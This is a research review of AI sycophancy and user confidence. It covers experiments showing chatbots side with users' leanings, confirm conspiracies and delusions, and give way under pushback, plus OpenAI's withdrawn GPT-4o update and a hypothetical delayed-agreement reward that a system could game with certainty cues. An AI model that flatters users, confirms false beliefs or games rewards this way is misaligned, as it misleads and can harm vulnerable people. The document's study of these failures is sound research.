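A chatbot that favours a user's opinion can still improve her judgment if it tells her something she had overlooked. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 kinds of decision, including estimating a tax bill, dividing savings between a bank account and shares, and deciding how much money to give a stranger.

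Each participant faced ten of the decisions and first said which way they were leaning on each. They then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes about some decisions but not others. Finally, they made their choice and rated how certain they were that it was the best one. The chatbot ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with or without an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

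The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the participant was leaning. Without a conversation, people who leaned in opposite directions made choices about 1.03 standard deviations apart. Despite its sycophancy, the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

That figure is probably somewhat too high. Three of the decisions offered only two options, so a chatbot that just made people's answers more random would also have narrowed the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' certainty about the better option, the narrowing fell to 0.14 standard deviations but remained significant.

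#### How one-sided advice can bring people together

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people have usually thought less about the case against their leaning than about the case for it. Suppose a chatbot gives someone three reasons for her choice and two against. If she had already thought of the three reasons for it but neither of the reasons against, the conversation may well move her towards the other side.

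One decision was a game in which three strangers each start with $3 and secretly choose how much to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 20%, and the players split it equally. Conlon and Schwardmann print conversations with two participants who both leaned towards contributing little. One put in $1.61 after the ordinary chatbot calculated that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, but that everyone would finish with $3.60 if all three contributed everything. The other put in nothing after the extra-sycophantic chatbot said that past experience was a good guide and that caution was reasonable.

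Two conversations can't establish the cause, but other results support the same explanation. Across the decisions, the chatbot narrowed the gap less when more of its considerations supported the user, and this predicted its effect better than its flattery did. Extra thinking time doesn't seem to explain the convergence, which was no greater for decisions that took people longer. Added randomness doesn't explain all of it either, because participants also became more accurate.

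The extra-sycophantic chatbot raised the share of supporting considerations to 77%. The convergence nearly disappeared with this version, but choices did not become significantly more polarised than without a chatbot.

People's confidence did diverge, however. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked participants how sure they were that the right answer lay above or below a set point, such as giving away half the money. The gap in these ratings between people who leaned in opposite directions was 0.12 standard deviations larger among those who talked to the extra-sycophantic chatbot than among those who had no conversation.

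#### What the experts expected

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts, mainly in economics, psychology and computer science. About 85% correctly expected the ordinary chatbot to be sycophantic, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices further apart. Only six correctly predicted the main result, that the chatbot would bring choices closer together even though its sycophancy pushed them apart.

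However, the 110 experts who made forecasts for individual decisions expected the chatbot to widen the gap by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations. Their mistake may have been to focus on the chatbot's bias and overlook how much people could still learn from it.

#### Accuracy and certainty

Seven of the decisions had a correct answer, so Conlon and Schwardmann could measure how far participants' answers were from it. The table gives improvements, in standard deviations, over making the same kinds of decision without a chatbot.

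| | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, decisions with a correct answer | 0.12 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Certainty, decisions with a correct answer | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Certainty, decisions without one | 0.12 | 0.19 |

With the ordinary chatbot, people became both more accurate and more certain, so at least some of their extra certainty was probably warranted. Comparing 0.12 with 0.14 can't show whether certainty rose by the right amount, because the first figure is based on the size of people's errors and the second on their ratings of how sure they felt. There is no natural way to convert a standard deviation of one into a standard deviation of the other.

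The extra-sycophantic chatbot seems to have made people more certain but less accurate. The difference in accuracy is uncertain because it was not statistically significant (p = .09) and was even smaller in a simpler analysis. The difference in certainty is much clearer for the decisions without a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann take the greater certainty on those decisions as a sign that the ordinary chatbot improved them, but their results with an extra-sycophantic chatbot give reason to doubt this. That chatbot raised certainty one and a half times as much as the ordinary one did, while giving people fewer reasons to reconsider. If greater certainty reflected better decisions, the more one-sided chatbot should not have raised certainty more.

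### Why the two experiments point different ways

In both experiments, people became more certain after talking to a chatbot with no instructions to flatter them. Very few people in the number game were right, while those in the decision experiment became somewhat more accurate. In the number game, a sequence such as 8-10-12 gave participants no reason to doubt "up by two", and they had little other information. The chatbot in the decision experiment could explain a problem or do a calculation, and more than a third of the considerations it raised went against the user's leaning.

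The comparison groups also differed. Batista and Griffiths compared the unmodified chatbot with one that supplied random examples, and had no group without a chatbot. Few people would guess "even numbers" from 2-4-6 alone, so the unmodified chatbot may have been no worse than no help. Conlon and Schwardmann compared their chatbot with no conversation, but not with an impartial adviser. Someone who hears three reasons for her choice and two against may do better than someone who hears none, but worse than someone who hears a fair selection.

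Another difference is that Conlon and Schwardmann mainly measured whether choices moved closer together, which is not the same as moving closer to the truth. If two people estimate a tax bill at $5,000 and $9,000, and a chatbot moves them to $6,500 and $7,500, their estimates have converged. Both are more accurate if the bill is $7,000, but if it is $10,000, the second person's estimate is now further off. The evidence that the chatbot helped comes from the separate measure of accuracy.

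The same rise in confidence can therefore be an improvement or a mistake. Suppose three groups of 100 people each go from 60% to 75% sure of their answers.

| Right answers before | Right answers after | What the rise in confidence did |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 75 | Kept pace with better answers |
| 60 | 60 | Made a well-judged group overconfident |
| 75 | 75 | Corrected a group that was too unsure |

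A questionnaire about certainty would give identical results for all three groups. The third is easy to overlook because its confidence became more realistic as it rose, even though its accuracy didn't improve. So although *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports that confidence rose after only three or four exchanges with the chatbot, we can't tell from that rise alone whether people became overconfident.

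### How well people judge their own answers

Other experiments have compared confidence with accuracy more directly. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

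In Shaw and Nave's first study, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone and 238 others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time.

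Having a chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers by nearly 12 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%. Average accuracy rose by only 5 or 6 points, to around 51%, because about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. If we read the confidence ratings as estimates of the share of right answers, people overestimated by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 points with it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

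A better chatbot could remove most of that overconfidence. If it had been right 90% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 67% of the puzzles right. Their confidence of 77% would then have been 10 points too high, a smaller error than people made working alone. The two errors would have been equal if the chatbot had been right about two-thirds of the time. Current models would do far better than that on these puzzles, so the experiment is stronger evidence that people struggle to notice a bad source than that using AI usually makes them overconfident.

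#### Overrating the chatbot

People can also be overconfident when a chatbot is meant to help them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. On average, participants solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. An earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems without AI, so the chatbot probably helped.

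Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. For a typical participant, a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. People with more technical knowledge of AI tended to overestimate their scores more, though the link was weak.

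Much of the overconfidence was there before the first problem. Participants predicted that they would solve 16.0 problems with AI, and their estimate rose by only half a point afterwards. They also thought the chatbot would have solved 17.7 problems on its own, but it averaged 13.7 in Fernandes and colleagues' tests. They overrated it about as much as they overrated themselves. They may have misjudged the chatbot more than their own reasoning, like the simulated user who wrongly assumes that her chatbot is impartial.

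A second study with 452 people found the same pattern, even though participants could earn money by judging their performance accurately. Most people rarely sent more than one message per problem, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT. Many copied in the question and accepted the reply. The researchers suggest that such short exchanges gave people too few clues about whether an answer was right.

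People may also underestimate how often they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use it on 33% of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. For the easier versions of the tasks, they expected 20% and the actual rate was 38%, and there was no evidence that AI saved time or effort. Someone who makes this mistake could give herself too much credit for a chatbot's answers, although this experiment did not test that.

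#### Cases where AI did not make people overconfident

AI can bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices worked on biology problems with or without AI models. Both groups were badly overconfident, but when people said they were 100% sure, those with AI scored about 45% on average, compared with 35% for those without.

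*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes an experiment in which 704 people practised with or without AI and then predicted their scores on a final test of six questions. On average they underestimated their scores, by 0.93 questions among those who had practised without AI and 0.53 among those who had practised with ordinary AI, but the differences between groups were not significant. Fernandes and colleagues' participants did not underestimate their performance, which may be because they were judging answers they had already produced with a chatbot's help rather than predicting a test score.

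*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a 2026 review, describes AI use as separating people's performance from their own estimates of it. That seems to summarize the results better than a general rise in overconfidence, because performance can improve while self-assessment stays poor, as in the law school problems, or both can improve, as in the biology tasks.

### Learning that a source is unreliable

People may not notice a chatbot's sycophancy even when it spoils their work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs. The faults included training data with ten examples of one category for every example of the other. Each student worked on one program with a chatbot that agreed with their mistaken ideas and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them.

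With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, spent more time on unhelpful advice and wrote worse programs. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The sample is small, but having each student use both versions makes the comparison more sensitive. Bo and colleagues also designed the chatbots to behave alike when a student had no misconception, so students who were right would have had little chance to tell them apart.

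Feedback can reduce a chatbot's influence, but not always enough to stop it from misleading people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an unhelpful model persuaded participants 61% of the time in an experiment where they were unsure of their own answers. Its influence fell to around chance level (21%) only when people were already very confident and had learned from feedback that it was consistently wrong. In trials without feedback, AI models changed people's answers 89% of the time when people were unsure and 44% when they were confident.

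If a chatbot gives someone a wrong answer about a tax bill, she may eventually learn of the mistake from the tax office. But if she asks whether she treated a friend fairly, or whether a policy is just, she may never receive a verdict she accepts. She could then consult an unreliable chatbot for years without finding out that she should trust it less.

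## What AI systems in use do, and what their incentives reward

Chatbots in everyday use agree with people more readily than other people do, particularly about relationships. Estimates of how often they agree when they shouldn't range from 9% to about 50%, largely because researchers have counted different kinds of conversations.

### How often chatbots side with their users

Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts by forum users whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document. They report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the advice requests, people endorsed the writer's action 39% of the time, and the models exceeded that by 48 points. The models endorsed the writer's action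 in 51% of the forum posts, and they endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

For the advice requests and harmful acts, these rates exclude replies that took no clear side. The median model took a side on 885 of the 3,027 advice requests, so roughly a quarter of its replies to those requests would have contained an explicit endorsement. That is still a high rate, given that the model had only the user's account of events.

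Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a lower rate of sycophancy in real conversations. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader rated 9% of them sycophantic, with higher rates for conversations about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%). Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the grader was also a Claude model. The lower figure doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who deliberately chose posts by people at fault. Many people who ask for advice have a sensible plan, and agreeing with them isn't sycophantic.

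Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and in 9% of other conversations. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* tested for a similar weakness in GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, by having a simulated user argue repeatedly for wrong answers. The ordinary model ended with 59.6% of its answers correct, while a version told to put accuracy before agreement ended with 81.9%. A user whose chatbot drops a sound objection may think she has won the argument, but the chatbot might well have given way whether or not she was right.

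The same researchers described each of 1,591 quarrels to the ordinary model twice, once from each person's side. In about 25% of them, the model told both people that they were not in the wrong. Both may sometimes have been blameless, but the figure rose to 63% for the same quarrels when the researchers told the model to be strongly agreeable.

### Differences between models, and over time

*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) compared 17 models and found sycophancy rates of 40% for the Mistral family, 35% for Qwen and 30% for Gemma, all of which anyone can download, but 12% for GPT and 11% for Gemini. Rates varied about as much by topic, from 39% for education and 32% for relationships and the workplace to 13% for health and 7% for the environment. The paper speculates that models hold firm where most people share a norm. If so, they are most likely to give in on questions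 where users have the fewest other checks on their views.

It is unclear whether the problem is getting worse. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models besides the two in their experiment. Every model gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the researchers found no significant rise in this imbalance among models released since 2024. In about a quarter of replies, the grader found no considerations on either side, and the researchers counted these as evenly balanced. This pulls every model's score towards neutral and could hide a small trend.

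Sycophancy can also rise and then fall across model generations. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0 models, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. The rise was statistically clear but small. Gemini 2.5's replies scored higher than Gemini 2.0's only 19 percentage points more often than they scored lower.

Most of the model families measured in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) were already sycophantic before post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training raised the rate of sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. Training on users' ratings, which reward agreement, is a common explanation for sycophancy, but these results show it can't be the full explanation. The paper also tried to predict which questions would make one large model, Tülu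 3, give way under pressure. A list based on the model's own previous training stage was 90% correct, but lists based on a sibling model were only about 50% correct. An audit of one model may therefore be a poor guide to where another will fail, even if the two are closely related.

Developers can reduce sycophancy. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented conversations about relationships. In a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, it was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that topic, though Anthropic cautions that other changes between the two models may have contributed. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6. It also reports slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which discourage or moralise too much and, if given to everyone, would be as poor a guide to who is right as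 constant agreement.

### False beliefs in ordinary conversations

Audits of what models write don't measure how it affects readers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of such effects in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Automated classifiers rated how far each conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation counted as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot.

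About 1 conversation in 1,300 was severe, and in about 1 in 2,100 the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. These rates are low, but they would mean about 76,000 severe conversations a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software.

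The false belief usually started with the user, who brought a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and returned with a larger one after Claude did. In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were conspiring against the user. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which a chatbot could hardly know from one side's account. Some users ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it at the end of the conversation.

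Sharma and colleagues did not measure certainty, and they saw each conversation in isolation, so a user who sounded sure may have been just as sure the day before. They think they probably undercounted adopted beliefs, because people rarely come back to report what happened. But rare events are also easy to overcount. If the classifier wrongly marked 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would make up about a quarter of the cases it marked severe.

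They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share carrying at least a moderate risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Conlon and Schwardmann's flat trend is compatible with this rise, because their messages never changed, while the people who rate Claude may have. For example, users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or the people who rate conversations may differ from those who did so a year earlier.

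### People who became sure of something false

Much more detail comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users whose logs all showed signs of delusional thinking. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change despite conflicting evidence, so these are extreme cases of certainty without support. About half the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel.

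Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages when they averaged across users, though their paper elsewhere gives a figure of more than 80%. The figures are high partly because the definition of sycophancy is broad enough to include summarising what the user just said, which chatbots did in 36% of messages and which good listeners also do. It is harder to excuse that the chatbots told users in 37.5% of messages that they or their ideas had great significance, and sometimes explained away evidence to the contrary.

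These conversations contained versions of several cues from the laboratory experiments. The chatbot's summaries repeated the user's view, often in grander terms. It also told users that other people admired them or soon would. When counterevidence came up, the chatbot dismissed it, which could make a theory seem to have survived a challenge that nobody had properly made. These cues appeared over thousands of messages, whereas the experiments typically used one cue once.

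*What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, describes emails that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, received in March 2025 from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died.

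Such cases can't show how common the problem is. The 19 users mostly volunteered because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, and Moore and colleagues left out logs without signs of delusion. Nobody knows how many users had similar conversations and were not harmed.

The logs are also weak evidence about cause. If 1 person in 10,000 developed a delusion each year whether or not they used a chatbot (an invented rate), that would include at least 80,000 of the more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users that Sharma and colleagues cite, and many of them would probably discuss it with ChatGPT. In the logs, chatbots endorsed and enlarged false beliefs when they could have questioned them, so they plausibly made some people worse. To estimate how many, researchers would need to follow similar people who used different chatbots or none.

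### Invented agreement

In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots claimed in 3.6% of their messages that other people admired or respected the user. A chatbot that tells a user she will soon be famous for her theory implies a consensus she can't check, because her supposed admirers don't exist yet or have never heard of her.

People also use AI to invent supporters in public. In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced that Russian actors had used AI to help create fictitious social media profiles, many posing as Americans, which promoted the Russian government's aims. Investigators searched 968 accounts. A reader who saw several of these accounts could reasonably have counted them as several people, although one operation ran them all.

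The announcement shows that operators thought it was worth faking public support, but it doesn't show that anyone became more certain after seeing it. A fake profile has no effect if nobody reads it, and one that argues for a view may persuade people through its arguments as well as by seeming to be another person who holds that view.

### Do people want a chatbot that agrees?

If people prefer agreement, companies that compete for users have a reason to supply it. Rathje and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people consistently preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to use them, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that extra sycophancy made a chatbot slightly less popular. The two studies compared different chatbots, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

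| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which did better with users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to challenge the user | Told to affirm the user | The affirming one |
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproved of the user's actions | Endorsed them | The endorsing one: quality ratings about 9–15% higher |
| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Told to put accuracy before agreement | Ordinary chatbot | The ordinary one: satisfaction 0.64 points higher out of 5 |
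| *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* | Ordinary chatbot | Told to be agreeable, mildly or strongly | No significant difference |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Ordinary chatbot | Told to support the user's leaning | The ordinary one: usefulness 0.07 points higher out of 5 |

People seem to dislike a chatbot that challenges them, but they don't seem to gain anything from one that agrees more than usual. Ordinary chatbots are already sycophantic, so companies probably have little to gain from making them agree more, and might lose some goodwill by making them agree less. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may be close to the level of agreement users like best.

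Extra sycophancy lowered enjoyment by only 0.03 points and the share of people who wanted the same chatbot again by only 1.5 percentage points, and the evidence for the second drop was weak. Using the newer GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o raised that share by about 5 percentage points. A company that wants more users would therefore gain more by improving its model than by making it more or less flattering.

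*Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* provides similar evidence. The models it found least sycophantic tended to score highest on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote between pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. Voters probably cared most about ability, so this doesn't show that they liked being contradicted. But a good enough model can evidently win votes without being unusually agreeable.

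What people want from a chatbot may depend on what they are asking. Someone estimating a tax bill needs the right figure, while someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want comfort. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people were more likely to ask for the chatbot's help with questions that had a correct answer and less likely to with moral ones. Tone may matter too. The accuracy-first chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* fell furthest behind on respect, by 0.71 to 0.81 points, although it had been instructed to be respectful. Its users may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

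### What companies have rewarded so far

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it because it made the model too flattering. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also reports that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

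The company released the update after most of its checks on the model's behaviour looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The Decoder, summarising the New York Times, reports that one version did best in these trials because people came back more often, although the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cared more about whether people got what they came for than about how long they stayed, and that it watches whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Returning is a reasonable sign of usefulness when someone needs help with spreadsheets, but not when someone comes back each night to hear that their theory is correct.

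Some users became strongly attached to the agreeable GPT-4o. They protested when OpenAI prepared to retire it in February 2026, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). But only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, so the protests don't show that demand for an agreeable model is widespread.

Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's users also gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with at least a moderate risk of distorting their beliefs, and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that clashed with their values, which they often said they regretted. Ratings can therefore alert a developer to harm that users notice, but not to false beliefs that users confidently hold.

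User ratings don't shape a model's behaviour directly, though. Developers often train a separate preference model to score replies, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models on 360 conversations designed to tempt Claude into taking over the user's judgment. For each conversation, they generated up to 32 replies and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgment. So selecting replies by this model's scores didn't encourage the problem as strongly as the user ratings might suggest, but it didn't reduce it much either.

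### A reward for agreement that lasts

Cheng and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues criticise training that relies on immediate approval. One remedy would be to wait a few weeks, ask people whether they still hold the view they took away from the conversation, and reward the system only if they do. This would stop rewarding flattery that soon wears off, but it would also reward anything that keeps people from changing their minds.

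Suppose a system argues for a policy to 100 people, and 60 of them agree. If 80% of those 60 still agree a month later, the system gets credit for 48. If it uses the same arguments but adds cues that make people surer, and 95% of the 60 still agree a month later, it gets credit for 57.

| What the system does | Agree at first | Of those, still agree later | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its usual arguments | 60 | 80% | 48 |
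| Gives the same arguments and adds certainty cues | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Finds better arguments | 66 | 85% | 56 |

A reward for immediate agreement would give the first two approaches the same score, so the incentive to add the cues comes from measuring agreement later. Without the cues, the system would have to persuade 71 people at the start to have 57 still agreeing later, assuming the usual 80% continue to agree. It might do that if the case for the policy is excellent, but it can use cues that make people feel surer to promote any policy, even a bad one.

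The system could learn to raise users' certainty without representing certainty or intending to raise it. During training it would produce many different replies, and those followed by lasting agreement would become more likely. If people who hear that others agree with them are slower to change their minds, replies that mention agreement would become more common, as would replies that restate the user's view. A system that remembers past conversations could restate that view for months with very little computation.

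A strong objection might change the user's mind, and the system would then lose its reward. But if the system raised no objections, it would give up whatever protection people gain from feeling that they have withstood one. The reward would therefore favour objections that seem serious but that the user can answer. Such an exchange might look balanced to anyone reading the transcript, but the reward would train the system not to act as Mill's opponent, who might win.

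Some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied would earn full credit under such a scheme. A user who came to believe in a conspiracy, acted on it and never doubted it again would count as a lasting success. The reward would be safer if people usually dropped false beliefs within a month, before the second question. They may do so with a mistake about a train timetable, but a false belief about what a former partner secretly feels takes much longer to correct.

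The size of this incentive is unknown. The 95% figure is invented, and most of the laboratory studies tracked the increase in certainty for only a few minutes. If the effect of the cues faded and 82% of people still agreed after a month, the credit would rise only from 48 to 49, and better arguments would be the easier way to raise it. Cues could backfire with people who have mixed feelings, since greater certainty sometimes makes their views less stable. If only 70% of them still agreed after a month, the credit would fall to 42. A system that could identify these people might learn to use the cues only on people whose thoughts already favored one side.

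OpenAI's April 2025 update comes closest to showing a system learning something like making agreement last by raising users' certainty, since OpenAI thinks that rewarding users' approval helped make its model more agreeable. But neither a thumbs-up nor a return visit measures whether a user still holds a particular view, so the episode doesn't show that the model learned to do this. Researchers could test whether a model would by training one copy on users' agreement right after a conversation and another on their agreement a month later, then checking whether the second copy made people more certain without giving them better reasons.

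## Tests that separate warranted confidence from manufactured certainty

To tell whether someone's confidence is warranted, researchers have to find out what it depends on. Her own rating of how sure she is isn't enough, because an invented poll and a good argument can raise it by the same amount. Researchers can compare her confidence with her accuracy, ask her to explain her view, tell her that a cue such as the poll was false, or give her a new objection.

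### Asking the same question later

A plain retest measures the share of people who give the same answer when researchers ask again later. It helps screen out casual answers, but it doesn't show why people kept their view.

Both well-founded and unfounded changes of mind can pass a retest. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), people discussed conspiracy theories about recent events, such as the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk, with an AI model that argued against the theories. A follow-up a month after the assassination suggested that part of the drop in belief had lasted. Someone who had become surer of a conspiracy theory and stayed sure for a month would have passed the same retest.

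A retest also doesn't show how well a view would hold up against a counterargument. *Consumer Conviction and Commitment* distinguishes persistence (lasting over time) from resistance (surviving a challenge). Suppose two students oppose a compulsory exam in both October and November, but one would drop her view at the first good objection while the other would ignore any objection. A retest would give the same result for both.

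A second question about certainty wouldn't show where that certainty came from, so a system could still pass the test by adding certainty cues to its usual arguments.

### Comparing confidence with accuracy

Researchers measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, by asking people questions with known answers. People answer each question and estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that they are right. The simplest score is average confidence minus the share of right answers.

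That score doesn't show whether people know which of their answers are right. Suppose Ana and Priya each get 12 of 20 questions right. Ana says she is 60% sure of every answer. Priya says she is 90% sure of ten answers, and gets nine of them right, and 30% sure of the other ten, and gets three right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Priya is much better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones.

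The Brier score captures this difference. It counts a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, squares the gap between that number and the stated probability, and averages the results, so lower is better:

- Ana: (12 × 0.4² + 8 × 0.6²) ÷ 20 = 0.24
- Priya: (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) ÷ 20 = 0.15

Where answers are available, as in the number game that Batista and Griffiths used, this is the most direct test of overconfidence.

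Studies of political knowledge suggest that the choice of measure matters. PsyPost's *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident* describes a test in which 216 Americans answered 60 political questions and 20 on general knowledge, and rated their confidence at two points. Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, compared students who rated their own political knowledge before a test with others who rated it afterwards. PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* reports that this study of nearly 2,000 students found little sign that the least knowledgeable overrate themselves in this way. The studies may disagree partly because rating one's knowledge in general is different from rating one's confidence in particular answers.

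*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that part of the apparent overconfidence of low scorers is regression to the mean, though researchers dispute how much. The lowest scorers on any test include people who were unlucky that day, and their estimates of their own ability will look too high even when accurate. Researchers can reduce this problem by using one set of questions to sort people by knowledge and another to measure their overconfidence.

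When a view can't be scored as right or wrong, as with "the exam is a bad idea", researchers can only test the factual claims behind it, for example about how well a single exam predicts later performance.

A student could score well on those facts and still have a misleading overall picture. If a chatbot told her ten true things against the exam and nothing in its favour, she could answer questions about all ten correctly and be rightly confident in each answer. Researchers should therefore also ask about the balance of the evidence, for example how many of the ten best studies found that such exams did harm.

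### Measuring clarity and correctness separately

Researchers can ask people to rate separately how clear they are about their attitude and how correct they think it is, then compare each rating with the same person's earlier one. Repeating an attitude mainly raises the clarity rating, while agreement from others mainly raises the correctness rating, so a single question about certainty would mix the two effects.

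Eaton and colleagues argue against averaging certainty with importance, knowledge and similar ratings into one score for attitude strength. They describe work by Visser (1998), who analysed the same ratings of capital punishment and abortion in two ways. An exploratory analysis grouped importance and knowledge, as if they reflected a single underlying quality. But when Visser tested that idea directly, it fitted the ratings badly, with errors of 0.37 and 0.39 on an index where 0.06 or less is acceptable. Treating importance and knowledge as separate reduced the errors to 0.03 and 0.06.

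Eaton and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask whether two ratings have the same causes and effects, not just whether they are correlated. For example, people who were certain of a policy view were less likely to find any candidate but their own acceptable, while how important they considered the view made no difference. By the same standard, researchers should measure clarity and correctness on separate scales, even though the two are often closely correlated.

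Measuring clarity and correctness on separate scales shows which feeling changed, but not whether the change was warranted. A chatbot penalised only for making users feel more certain that their view is correct could ask them to restate it repeatedly. They would feel clearer about their view and probably be harder to persuade, but the chatbot's score would not change.

### Asking people to explain their view

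Tormala and Rucker distinguish how much people know about an issue from how much they feel they know. A quiz measures actual knowledge. But a student could know a new exam's pass rate, cost and date without understanding how it would affect anyone's education, so researchers also ask for explanations.

People often believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Rozenblit and Keil first demonstrated it in 2002. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zips and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell. People overestimated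 their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

#### Does explaining a policy change people's views?

In *Political extremism is supported by an illusion of understanding* (2013), Fernbach and three colleagues asked people to explain in detail how a political policy would work. Afterwards, people felt they understood the policy less and took more moderate positions. Listing reasons for their preference did not have these effects. Explaining also reduced people's donations to political groups. If these results were reliable, asking for an explanation would be a simple way to reduce unwarranted confidence.

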